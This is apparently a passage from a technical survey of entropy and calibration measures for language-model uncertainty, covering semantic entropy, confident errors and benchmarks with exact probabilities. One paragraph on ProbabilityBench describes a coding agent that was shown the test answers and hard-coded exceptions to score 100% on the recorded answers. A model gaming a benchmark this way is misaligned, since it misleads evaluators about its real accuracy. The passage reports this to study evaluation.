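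### How many meanings ten samples miss

Ten answers can't show every meaning that a model might produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that the discrete version is therefore too low on average at the usual sample sizes. McCabe and colleagues borrow methods from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few days of sightings.

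The main clue is the number of meanings seen exactly once. If many of the sightings are one-offs, more species probably remain unseen. The Good–Turing formula estimates how much of the distribution a sample has covered as one minus the number of one-offs divided by the sample size. In the *Middlemarch* sample, Austen and Brontë each came up once in ten answers, so the estimated coverage is 0.8, and dividing the three observed meanings by 0.8 gives an estimate of 3.75 meanings in all. (Strictly, the formula estimates the share of probability covered. Unseen meanings tend to be rare ones, so the true number could well be higher.)

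A related adjustment scales down each observed frequency by the coverage, then gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed. It raises the estimate for *Middlemarch* from 0.64 to 1.00 nats. The adjusted estimate can be too high for an individual question. If all the unsampled strings were other ways of naming Eliot, the true entropy would be 0.61 nats.

McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing count with a second estimate, based on graded similarity between the answers, and take the larger. They tested this on five models and four datasets, using the semantic entropy from a hundred samples as the reference. Their version had a lower mean squared error than the plain discrete version in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The biggest gains were in biomedicine, where the error for Mistral 7B fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The reference is also an estimate,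 made with the summed string probabilities that Park and Cho criticise, so the comparison shows only that their version can bring a ten-sample estimate closer to the hundred-sample one.

McCabe and colleagues also compared how well different scores detect wrong answers. Two estimates of the number of meanings, including their own, ranked above all but one of the other methods that need only a model's text. Neither estimate is an entropy or uses the relative frequencies of the common answers. For detecting errors, the number of candidate answers an uncertain model has seems to matter at least as much as how it divides its probability between them.

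Others have tried to get more from each sample. Park and Cho steer the model away from answers it has already given by lowering the probability of any next token that would bring the new answer closer to an old one. This finds rare meanings sooner but distorts how often each meaning appears, so they weight each answer by its original probability divided by its probability with steering. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only one answer, and so less computation. It groups tokens with similar meanings in advance and adds up their probabilities at each step. This can merge "couch" with "sofa", but sentences that state the same facts in a different order are harder to match one token at a time.

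### Near-zero token entropy in small models

The largest reported gap between the two kinds of entropy is in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), which tested models small enough for a laptop on five sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and test, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. But when Mudgal sampled five answers to each question, the answers often differed. On one HellaSwag question whose correct answer was B, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Its five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.92 bits.

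These two measurements can't describe the same distribution. For a single-letter answer, the entropy over answers should nearly equal the token entropy at the letter. Mudgal reports that the tokens in such replies had probabilities above 0.999. A model that gives D that probability would produce five Ds in a row more than 99% of the time. Something must have differed between the two runs, such as the prompt, or the entropy may have been calculated after a filter removed all but the most likely token.

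The result is still a useful warning about software, because an engineer who logs token entropy may be logging the output of such a filter. But it isn't good evidence that small models are certain of each token and uncertain of the answer. The study is also smaller than its 35 combinations suggest, since they pair only four different small models with larger ones, and each combination has only 20 to 50 questions.

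### Where merging by meaning breaks down

Semantic entropy depends on the classifier grouping answers correctly. The model looks less certain than it is if the classifier splits one meaning into two groups, and more certain if it merges two meanings. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of the first mistake, in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The two-way rule put these in separate groups, as with "1969" and "July 1969" for the Moon landing, so semantic entropy flagged a confabulation although all the answers agreed with the reference, while string entropy correctly did not.

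A stricter or looser rule for grouping answers would fix some errors and introduce others. A historian might need the exact day, and a doctor would not want "take it daily" and "take 5 mg daily" in the same group. Farquhar and colleagues switched from DeBERTa to GPT-3.5 for judging entailment because GPT-3.5's judgments agreed well with people's, but no classifier can determine which details matter to the user unless the question makes that clear.

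Long answers are harder still, because two paragraphs may agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth. Mutual entailment then fails, and the method puts them in separate groups, just as it would if they had nothing in common. With enough detail, every sample ends up in its own group, and the entropy reaches its maximum, log 10 for ten samples, whether the samples differ on one minor date or on the entire story.

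Sampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies, a resampled sentence might be about the person's family in one version and their profession in the next. The model was uncertain about the order of the facts, but not necessarily about the facts themselves. So they broke each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy across its questions.

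This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, in a test on 150 claims about 21 little-known people. But it adds two steps that can fail. A badly worded question can have several right answers, which raises the entropy of a true claim, and a question that gives away part of the claim can lower the entropy of a false one.

### Confident errors

Grouping answers by meaning more accurately and taking more samples can't help if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to detect such errors. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

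In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model can answer a question correctly but confidently gives a wrong answer in a different context. These errors differ from those caused by a false belief, such as a misconception the model picked up in training. The researchers first selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with its most probable answer and five times with random sampling. They then added a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, Alice asks Bob test questions, and Bob is the weaker student and only needs to pass.

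The models now got some of the questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold. Training to follow instructions made this worse. The most confident 20% or so of errors had a token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

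The range of 10% to 40% is weaker evidence than it seems, because any imperfect measure will leave some errors on the wrong side of the best threshold, and these could be there by chance. Simhi and colleagues tested that explanation by checking whether the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error after either introduction did so after both, compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlap was greater than chance for every model, dataset and measure. It was usually smaller for semantic entropy, which they calculated with the 2023 formula, at 17% for the same model and dataset.

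So the errors are systematic, but the introductions make them harder to interpret. A good predictor of text should assign some probability to a weak student's wrong answers, and a model that confidently predicts Bob will make a common mistake may still be able to give the right answer. The child's request for help also produced confident errors, and these are harder to explain this way because nothing in the request suggests that the reply should be wrong. An engineer has reason to worry in either case, because real prompts are full of irrelevant context and the score doesn't show when that context has changed the answer.

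These figures leave out the more ordinary kind of confident error, in which the model never had the right answer. Gemma 3 1B is a likely case in Mudgal's tests. It gave nearly the same answers every time, and its semantic entropy was close to zero on all five tests, although its accuracy ranged from 40% to 65%.

### Does consistency amount to more than consistency?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) generalize from these failures in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, arguing that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are "just unsupervised clustering". Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups and measures how concentrated the groups are. Other methods draw a graph of the similarities between answers and estimate how many clusters it has. Both approaches use only the model's own output, so they can show that the answers agree but not that they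 are true. In the slides for their talk, a model asked for the capital of Australia wrongly replies "Sydney" three times, and a user decides to trust it because it is confident.

They don't call token entropy clustering, since it groups nothing. But the underlying complaint applies equally to it because it too depends only on the model's probabilities, as we would expect from Tomov and colleagues' proof about scores of this kind.

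Chen and colleagues add that the methods mostly pick out different questions as uncertain. They ranked the questions in a science test by three different scores, using Qwen2.5-32B's answers, and compared the most uncertain 10% from each ranking. Any two of these groups shared between 15% and 37% of their questions, whereas two random groups would share 10%. The scores also depend on settings that have no correct value. For example, when the sampling temperature is near zero, all the answers are identical and the AUROC often falls to 0.5.

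The paper considers the reply that consistency predicts correctness well enough to be useful, and the *Nature* study supports this reply. Its test counted every wrong answer as an error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, and the AUROC was still 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues infer that a large share of those models' mistakes were arbitrary. This is plausible for questions with one right answer, because a model that has learned the answer tends to repeat it, while one that is guessing can give many different wrong answers.

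Chen and colleagues answer that a good average can hide the most dangerous cases. An invented example shows that both sides can be right. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Its samples agree on one meaning or they don't:

| | Samples agree | Samples disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 560 | 140 |
| Wrong answers | 66 | 234 |

The AUROC is 0.79, the same as in the *Nature* study. Accepting only the unanimous answers lowers the error rate from 30% to 10.5% but discards 140 right answers. That is an improvement for a trivia app, but the 66 remaining errors all have the strongest sign of certainty the method can give. Drawing more samples would remove only the errors where the samples agreed by chance.

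To expose such errors, Chen and colleagues propose allowing a score to flag fewer than 0.1% of right answers and measuring how many wrong answers it still flags, a test borrowed from privacy research. A threshold that strict flags only the most scattered answers, so the test measures how well a score detects the most obvious errors rather than confident ones. The error rate among the answers with the lowest entropy, 66 out of 626 in the example, measures confident error more directly.

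Another defence of semantic entropy is that it is meant to measure a model's uncertainty, not whether its answers are true. If a model assigns high probability to the false answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an accurate measure of its uncertainty should be low, and the error is in the model rather than the measure. Chen and colleagues accept that such a measure is useful for studying models, but say it is no safeguard if it rates a false answer as certain. They also observe that researchers evaluate these scores by AUROC against correct answers, which makes sense only if they expect uncertainty to indicate whether an answer is correct. They propose using outside evidence, by breaking an answer into single claims and checking each one against search engines, databases or, for mathematics, a proof checker.

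## Tests in which the correct probabilities are known

Question-answering tests usually mark each answer right or wrong against a single reference. Such tests show whether entropy predicts errors, but not whether a model's probabilities are spread as widely as they should be. For example, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* might give "Elsa" a probability of 0.6 and "Anna" 0.4. Both answers are correct, but if the benchmark lists only Elsa, the model's log loss is 0.74 bits. The loss is the same for a model that is unsure which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack and gives "insulin" a probability of 0.6.

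Adding more questions doesn't help researchers tell ambiguity from ignorance, because each question still has a single recorded answer. An average loss of 1 bit could come from a perfect forecaster of coin tosses or from someone who knows nothing about a list of yes-or-no facts. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions whose correct distribution they know, or at least pairs of questions where they know which distribution is wider.

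### Answer distributions counted from Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues built two datasets of this kind, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, by adding probabilities to existing collections of ambiguous questions. For each correct answer, they counted how often it appears in English Wikipedia together with the main words of the question, and used an entailment model to check that the text states the fact. Each answer's share of the total became its probability. "Elsa" had a count of 188 and "Anna" 91, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.63 nats. The three components of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen) had nearly equal counts and an entropy of 1.1 nats.

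To estimate a model's distribution, they sampled 30 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They gave a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer that never came up. The model's ignorance is the KL divergence between the correct distribution and this estimate. A model that always answers "Elsa" has zero entropy and an ignorance of about 0.87 nats. A model that answers "Elsa" and "Anna" equally often has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an ignorance of 0.06 nats.

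The tests used base and instruction-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each score below is the chance that a measure correctly identifies which of two questions the model is more ignorant about, so guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers all six models. TriviaQA, where every question has one answer, is included for comparison.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
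| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| One minus the probability of the likeliest answer string | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Graded similarity between sampled answers | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network trained on internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
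| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every measure does much worse on the ambiguous questions, as the theorems predict for scores that use only the model's distribution. Iterative prompting, which checks whether a model changes its answer when the prompt includes a wrong one, does no better, although it was designed for ambiguous questions. On the most ambiguous questions, several measures scored below 0.5, so higher entropy was associated with less ignorance.

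The contrast was sharper in larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion one, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their high entropy does indicate ignorance. A better model has high entropy mainly on questions with several correct answers.

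The paper describes the scores under ambiguity as close to random, which is more accurate for MAQA* than for AmbigQA*. When the task was only to separate questions with an ignorance above log 2 from the rest, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA* and 0.56 on MAQA* for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Semantic entropy probably did better on AmbigQA* because many of its questions have one dominant answer and so are hardly ambiguous.

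All these results depend on the assumption that the counts give the correct probabilities. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counting on two other large text collections and got similar distributions and scores, so the choice of Wikipedia matters little. But the counts may be a poor standard even if they are stable. Elsa appears twice as often as Anna in Wikipedia, yet both answers are equally correct, so it is odd to call a model partly ignorant for naming them equally often. The argument for using the counts is that an ideal model with unlimited training text would reproduce the frequencies in that text. Models match the reference distributions better on questions with higher counts, but Tomov and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as the training text grows without limit.

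They also allowed for error in the counts by treating the reference as uncertain, which lowered semantic entropy's score on MAQA* from 0.55 to as low as 0.50. They take this as support for their conclusion, but a less exact reference would lower any measure's score, so part of the gap between TriviaQA and MAQA* may come from error in the counts.

Ignorance in this sense also has little to do with giving wrong answers. The model that always outputs "Elsa" is never wrong, and someone who needs only one correct name has no reason to distrust it.

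### Coins, dice and stated odds

We know the probabilities for a fair coin without collecting any data. *Certain but not Probable?* reports a test in which GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model made ten kinds of random choice, such as rolling a die or picking a playing card. Each prompt had two versions, only one of which explicitly asked for a fair or random choice. Each model answered every prompt five times and gave only the result.

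Every answer was valid, in the sense that no die came up 7. But both models got heads on all ten coin tosses and a 4 on all ten rolls. With the explicit wording, the average entropies in bits were:

| Choice | Correct entropy | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Die | 2.58 | 0.45 | 1.16 |

Asking for randomness helped in some cases and hurt in others. GPT-4.1's entropy when choosing a Shakespeare play rose from 0.89 to 2.98 bits, while DeepSeek's entropy when choosing a playing card fell from 0.29 to 0.06 bits, and DeepSeek nearly always drew the seven of hearts.

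The entropies for the other seven choices deserve less weight, because each has more possible outcomes than the 20 tokens whose probabilities the companies reveal. The prompt about throwing a dart at a map, for example, has a correct entropy of 7.96 bits, equivalent to about 248 equally likely countries. If a model chose perfectly at random and each country began with a different token, the top 20 tokens would hold only 8% of the probability, and the measured entropy would be 0.75 bits with all other tokens grouped as "other". GPT-4.1's measured entropy was 3.0 bits, so a low figure here is not evidence of a poor distribution. The probability of the chosen token doesn't have this problem. For GPT-4.1 it averaged 0.19, almost fifty times the correct value, which shows that the model's choices were far from random.

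In follow-up chats, both models could explain the correct probabilities. Their token probabilities also accurately predicted what they would write, since a model that gives "heads" 0.999 will write "heads". It would be a mistake to read 0.999 as the probability that the coin lands heads.

This study followed *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), in which the prompts state the odds. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, so the entropy of its prediction was about 0.03 bits when it should have been almost exactly 1.

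Lovering and colleagues tested twelve models of the time, all trained to follow instructions, on about 200,000 problems. The problems involved coloured marbles, short stories with two possible outcomes, or choosing a random whole number from an interval. Entropy was too low on average in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and problem type. On the marble and story problems, which both had two options, a crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any model.

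Irrelevant details also affected the models' probabilities. When a prompt listed purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including the half in which white marbles were more common. Base models had higher entropies than their instruction-trained versions, so post-training accounts for much of the excess concentration of probability.

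### Simulated cases with exact posteriors

Random choices involve no evidence, but a doctor or an engineer has to combine several clues. Dixon tested this kind of reasoning with simulated cases. Each case has three possible states, and the rules of the simulation determine the exact posterior, the probability of each state given the evidence. Two small OpenAI models read the evidence and replied with one of three codes, each standing for a state. Each model saw each of 520 cases five times. The three codes together accounted for more than 99.9999% of the probability the models assigned to possible replies.

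The entropy of the code probabilities had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the exact posterior, so cases where the model was nearly certain of its reply were no more clear-cut, on average, than cases where it was uncertain. After a calibration step, the correlation was 0.742.

The calibration step works on ratios of probabilities. If the codes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the first step is to calculate

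x = log(p₁/p₃) and y = log(p₂/p₃)

The same calculation on the exact posterior gives two target numbers. Dixon used 240 of the cases to fit a formula for each target: a constant plus multiples of x and y. For a new case, the formulas turn the model's x and y into corrected values, which are then exponentiated and rescaled to give three probabilities that add up to one. Changing the temperature is a special case in which x and y are both divided by the same number. The constants remove a standing preference for one of the codes, which changing the temperature can't do.

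Suppose, for example, that a model assigns probabilities to two states. It weighs the evidence perfectly but then multiplies the odds of state A by 20, perhaps because it is biased toward the letter A.

| | Exact posterior for A and B | Its entropy | Model's probabilities | Their entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced case | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.28 bits |
| Clear case | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.00 bits |

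The model's entropy is low when the evidence is balanced and high when the evidence is clear. Yet dividing the model's odds by 20 recovers both posteriors exactly. Raw entropy can therefore be useless even when the underlying probabilities contain the needed information.

On 100 cases not used for fitting, the corrected probabilities were close to the exact ones for both models, with an average Jensen–Shannon error (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of about 0.04. Of the remaining squared error, 98% for one model and 99% for the other was the same in every repeat, so asking the model more times would hardly have reduced it.

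Dixon attributes the improvement to both calibration and the grouping of phrases by meaning. In this test, however, each state had just one code, so there was nothing to group and the improvement must have come from calibration. The method also requires a list of possible states, fixed in advance, and exact posteriors for a few hundred similar cases, neither of which people with an ordinary question have. Some cases with different posteriors also produced nearly identical code probabilities, and no formula can distinguish those cases.

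The formulas may also need refitting when the prompt changes. In a smaller test, Dixon reworded the prompts without changing the information, and the estimates stayed within a preset margin 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered those rates to 71% and 81%.

### Exact probabilities for written cases

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also simulates cases with exact probabilities, but it describes each one in a memo of ordinary prose and tests more recent models. It scores the probability that a model reports, not its token entropy, so its results are not direct evidence about entropy. Reported and token probabilities can differ. In a separate test by Dixon on 200 summaries of financial markets, the state with the highest phrase probability was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for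 the state to which the same model assigned the highest number.

In the benchmark's three simulated worlds, a model predicts whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI worker has leaked a secret. A fixed rule determines the outcome, but the memo leaves out some of the facts that the rule uses. The exact probability is the share of situations consistent with the memo that lead to the outcome, with each situation weighted by how likely it is.

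The leak is the easiest to work through. An AI worker files reports under names that contain 16 random letters. Half the time it replaces one of them, at a position that depends on the type of report, with a secret letter. The memo gives the file name and says that the secret is, for example, between e and h. If the letter at the relevant position is outside that range, there was no leak. Suppose it is inside. A leak would always put it there, and chance would do so 4 times in 26. Leaks and non-leaks were equally likely at the start, so the probability of a leak is

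1/(1 + 4/26) = 26/30, or 0.87

Models are not given the rule and have to infer it from earlier memos with known outcomes. Each fact always appears in the same phrase, so the wording doesn't add or remove information, and the exact probability given the facts is also exact given the memo.

With exact probabilities, Dai and colleagues can calculate each forecast's KL divergence from the truth, which detects a fault that calibration error misses. A forecaster who says 50% for every file is perfectly calibrated, because half the files contain a leak, but has a KL divergence of 0.47 nats. Forecasts are calibrated if they are right on average among cases with the same forecast, but their KL divergence is zero only if they are right for every case.

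Calibration error is also hard to estimate from samples. In the other two worlds, Dai and colleagues estimated a stricter version that measures error within subgroups. The estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, even for the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero.

The comparison covered sixteen models, each with 25 example memos. Eight were generative models, which wrote out a probability, and eight were decision models, which return a probability without writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on leaks and defaults. Both are generative models and cost much more than most of the others. Of the fourteen results for which no other model was both cheaper and closer to the true probabilities, ten came from decision models.

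More examples didn't always help. In the paper-acceptance world, going from no examples to fifty lowered the KL divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.25 to 0.20 nats, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small generative model, from 0.20 to 0.41. The benchmark's published entropies imply that forecasting the overall acceptance rate, 24%, for every paper would give a divergence of 0.36 nats. With fifty examples, Luna therefore did worse on average than this constant forecast.

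The exact probabilities also reveal inflated scores. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers while it wrote a program to detect leaks. The program learned the rule and added a list of eleven files where the secret letter had appeared by accident, though nobody could know from the memos that those eleven were accidents. It got 100% of the recorded answers right, so a benchmark with one recorded answer per case would have ranked it first. Measured against the exact probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, lower than the 98.2% of the best possible rule.

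### Answer sets of different sizes

Nobody can write down the correct distribution for "Write a poem", but it is surely wider than the one for "Write a poem about the moon". In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) made 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one allows more answers than the other. Some pairs add a restriction, as when "Name a river" becomes "Name a river in Brazil". Others offer a choice of two colours in one prompt and six in the other. Five instruction-trained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answered each prompt ten times, and the researchers checked how often each measure gave the higher value to the prompt with more possible answers.

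| Measure | Pairs ordered correctly, range over five models |
| --- | --- |
| Length-corrected entropy | 42%–61% |
| Semantic entropy | 48%–58% |
| Similarity of the words used | 52%–67% |
| EigenScore, with a separate embedding model | 59%–75% |
| EigenScore, averaged over the model's own layers and tokens | 59%–72% |

Both entropies performed close to chance, and EigenScore did better. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measures how widely the ten answers scatter, using the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix. This is a kind of entropy, but unlike Shannon's it depends on how far apart the answers are. That may explain its advantage on creative prompts, where semantic entropy is close to its maximum for both prompts in a pair because ten poems rarely mean the same thing. The choice of embedding matters, though. The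 original version of EigenScore, which uses a different embedding, ordered only 49% to 57% of the pairs correctly.

The test assumes that a model's answers are more varied when the prompt allows more. If a model writes much the same story whenever it is asked for anything except a poem about the moon, a measure that correctly detects the lack of variety will lose a point. Low scores therefore reflect a mixture of poor measures and models whose answers vary too little. EigenScore found a signal in the same models, so this lack of variety can't fully explain entropy's poor results.

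Yu and colleagues also used 1,740 real prompts, some of them too vague to answer without a clarifying question. EigenScore computed with a separate embedding model was higher on average for the vague prompts in all five models. Length-corrected entropy was significantly lower for the vague prompts in three of the five, although a useful warning sign would be higher.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) varied the source of uncertainty while keeping the topic the same. They started with questions that have several answers and wrote three versions of each, which gave them 539 questions of each type. One version has a single correct answer. Another has several correct answers, any of which will do, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the right response is to ask what the user means.

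They gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4.1, and tested 16 measures of uncertainty. The score shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones. Discarding at random scores 0, and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are averages over the five models:

| Measure | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, mixed with vague questions | All three types |
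| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures did worse when there was any source of uncertainty besides the model's lack of knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues found that the two added sources, multiple valid answers and vague questions, cause opposite kinds of failure. This is as one would expect, since having several valid answers can raise the entropy of a correct response, while a model that always answers the same reading of a vague question can be consistent and still wrong. Semantic density, which combines answer probabilities with similarity of meaning, did best on questions with one answer, but sequence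 entropy and semantic entropy scored highest when all three types of question were mixed.

Both studies drew on the same collection of multi-answer questions, but entropy looks much more useful in the tests by Goloburda and colleagues than in those by Tomov and colleagues because the studies use it for different tasks. Goloburda and colleagues count any valid answer as correct, so entropy only has to identify wrong answers, and a model that has learned none of the valid answers will often give more varied answers than one that has learned two. Tomov and colleagues test whether entropy indicates how far a model's probabilities are from a reference, which is harder and, for many users, less important.

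Where the designs overlap, entropy is consistently a better guide to ignorance when every question has the same number of acceptable answers than when the number varies. The results also suggest that a model may have the information even when its entropy is misleading. Dixon's formulas recovered good probabilities from codes whose raw entropy was useless, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek could explain odds that their own token probabilities didn't reflect, and EigenScore detected differences in breadth that both entropies mostly missed. But each method needs something besides the entropy figure: solved cases, a second question or a way to compare meanings.

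## Calibration and entropy before and after post-training

For most questions nobody knows the correct distribution, but researchers can still compare a model's entropy with its actual log loss. Entropy is the log loss that an honest forecaster expects. If the forecaster is calibrated, its actual log loss equals its entropy on average.

### Why entropy and log loss should match

Take all the occasions on which a forecaster states the same probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on. If the full distribution is calibrated, outcome i happens on a share pᵢ of those occasions and costs −log pᵢ each time. The average log loss is therefore −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is the entropy of the forecast. The same is true of every other forecast, so over all of them

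average log loss = average entropy

This requires every probability to be calibrated, not just that of the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and they are correct 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. The model's confidence in its most likely answer is calibrated, but its entropy is 0.94 bits while its average log loss is 1.62 bits.

Matching averages don't prove calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a model gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of p, and such answers are right with frequency f, its log loss exceeds its entropy by

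(p − f) log(p/(1 − p))

For p above one half, this is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Here are two equally large groups of questions:

| Group | Stated confidence | Answers right | Entropy (bits) | Log loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 90% | 80% | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Second | 75% | 95% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Both together | | | 0.64 | 0.64 |

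Checking each group separately reveals the problem here, but not in every case. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a desert, for example, the forecast's entropy and log loss are both one bit, whatever the weather.

Calibration doesn't require low entropy either. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a weather map sorts the days into a quarter with a 90% chance of rain and three quarters with a 10% chance. Three forecasters use this information differently:

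| Forecast | Average entropy (bits) | Average log loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% every day | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% or 10%, following the map | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 99% or 1%, following the map | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The first two forecasters are calibrated, although the first ignores the map and has almost twice the entropy of the second. Entropy measures how concentrated a forecast is, which statisticians call its sharpness, while calibration measures whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies. The third forecaster is overconfident but still has a lower log loss than the first, so an overconfident forecast can be more useful than a calibrated one that gives little information.

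### Entropy in text that a model writes

Lufkin and colleagues found that base models' average surprisal on human text exceeded their entropy by at most 4%. In that test, the models predicted each token from text a person had written. When a model generates a long text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead, and its entropy can drift.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the texts it generates equals its log loss on human texts. The calibration error is

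entropy of the model's own texts − log loss on human texts

A model with a positive error is underconfident and tends to write incoherently, while one with a negative error is overconfident and tends to repeat itself.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced this comparison and found large positive errors. GPT-2's log loss on human text was 4.6 bits per token, equivalent to an even choice among 23.7 next tokens. Its entropy in its own long texts was 5.9 bits per token, equivalent to an even choice among 61.2. The three other models they tested also had higher entropy in their own texts.

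A tiny error per token can cause this. A model could predict perfectly except for a 1 in 1,000 chance at every token of writing a meaningless token, after which it picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. This flaw adds only 0.001 nats per token to the model's loss on human text, because human text never contains the meaningless token. But when the model generates its own text, 63% of its texts contain the meaningless token within the first thousand tokens, and every token after it has an entropy of 15.6 bits.

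Braverman and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the drift. If a model's excess log loss is ε per token, the gap between its entropy and its log loss over T tokens is at most about

√(2ε(T + 1)) × log M

where M is the size of the vocabulary. For the imaginary model above, this comes to 15.3 nats per token. Entropy can't exceed log M, or 10.8 nats, so the limit rules out nothing. They also show that no better limit holds in the worst case. A good log loss therefore guarantees very little about the entropy of long generated texts.

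Entropy still rises as larger models generate text. Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy of the models' own continuations rose.

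Cao and colleagues modeled calibration error as a power of model size. The exponent was about −0.13 on ordinary text and −0.35 on code for the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For two older families, it was about zero on text and −0.2 on code. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data.

Cao and colleagues suggest that models go wrong after producing something that was rare in their training data. In a simplified version, a model derails whenever it writes a token that occurred exactly once in that data. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a token scales as the number of training tokens raised to the power 1/α − 1. In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls as the data grows, because more data keeps adding new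 rare tokens. In code α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. These predictions are close to the measured values, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

When Qwen2.5-14B continued Wikipedia passages, its good writing had medium entropy. Its lowest-entropy texts were repetitive or copied from the training data, and one was little more than a list of tropical storms.

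The usual remedy is to lower the temperature or remove unlikely tokens before sampling. In these tests, lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text, because the model gave less probability to unusual text that people do write. Training a model to follow instructions also reduced entropy and raised log loss, and the largest instruction-trained models had too little entropy.

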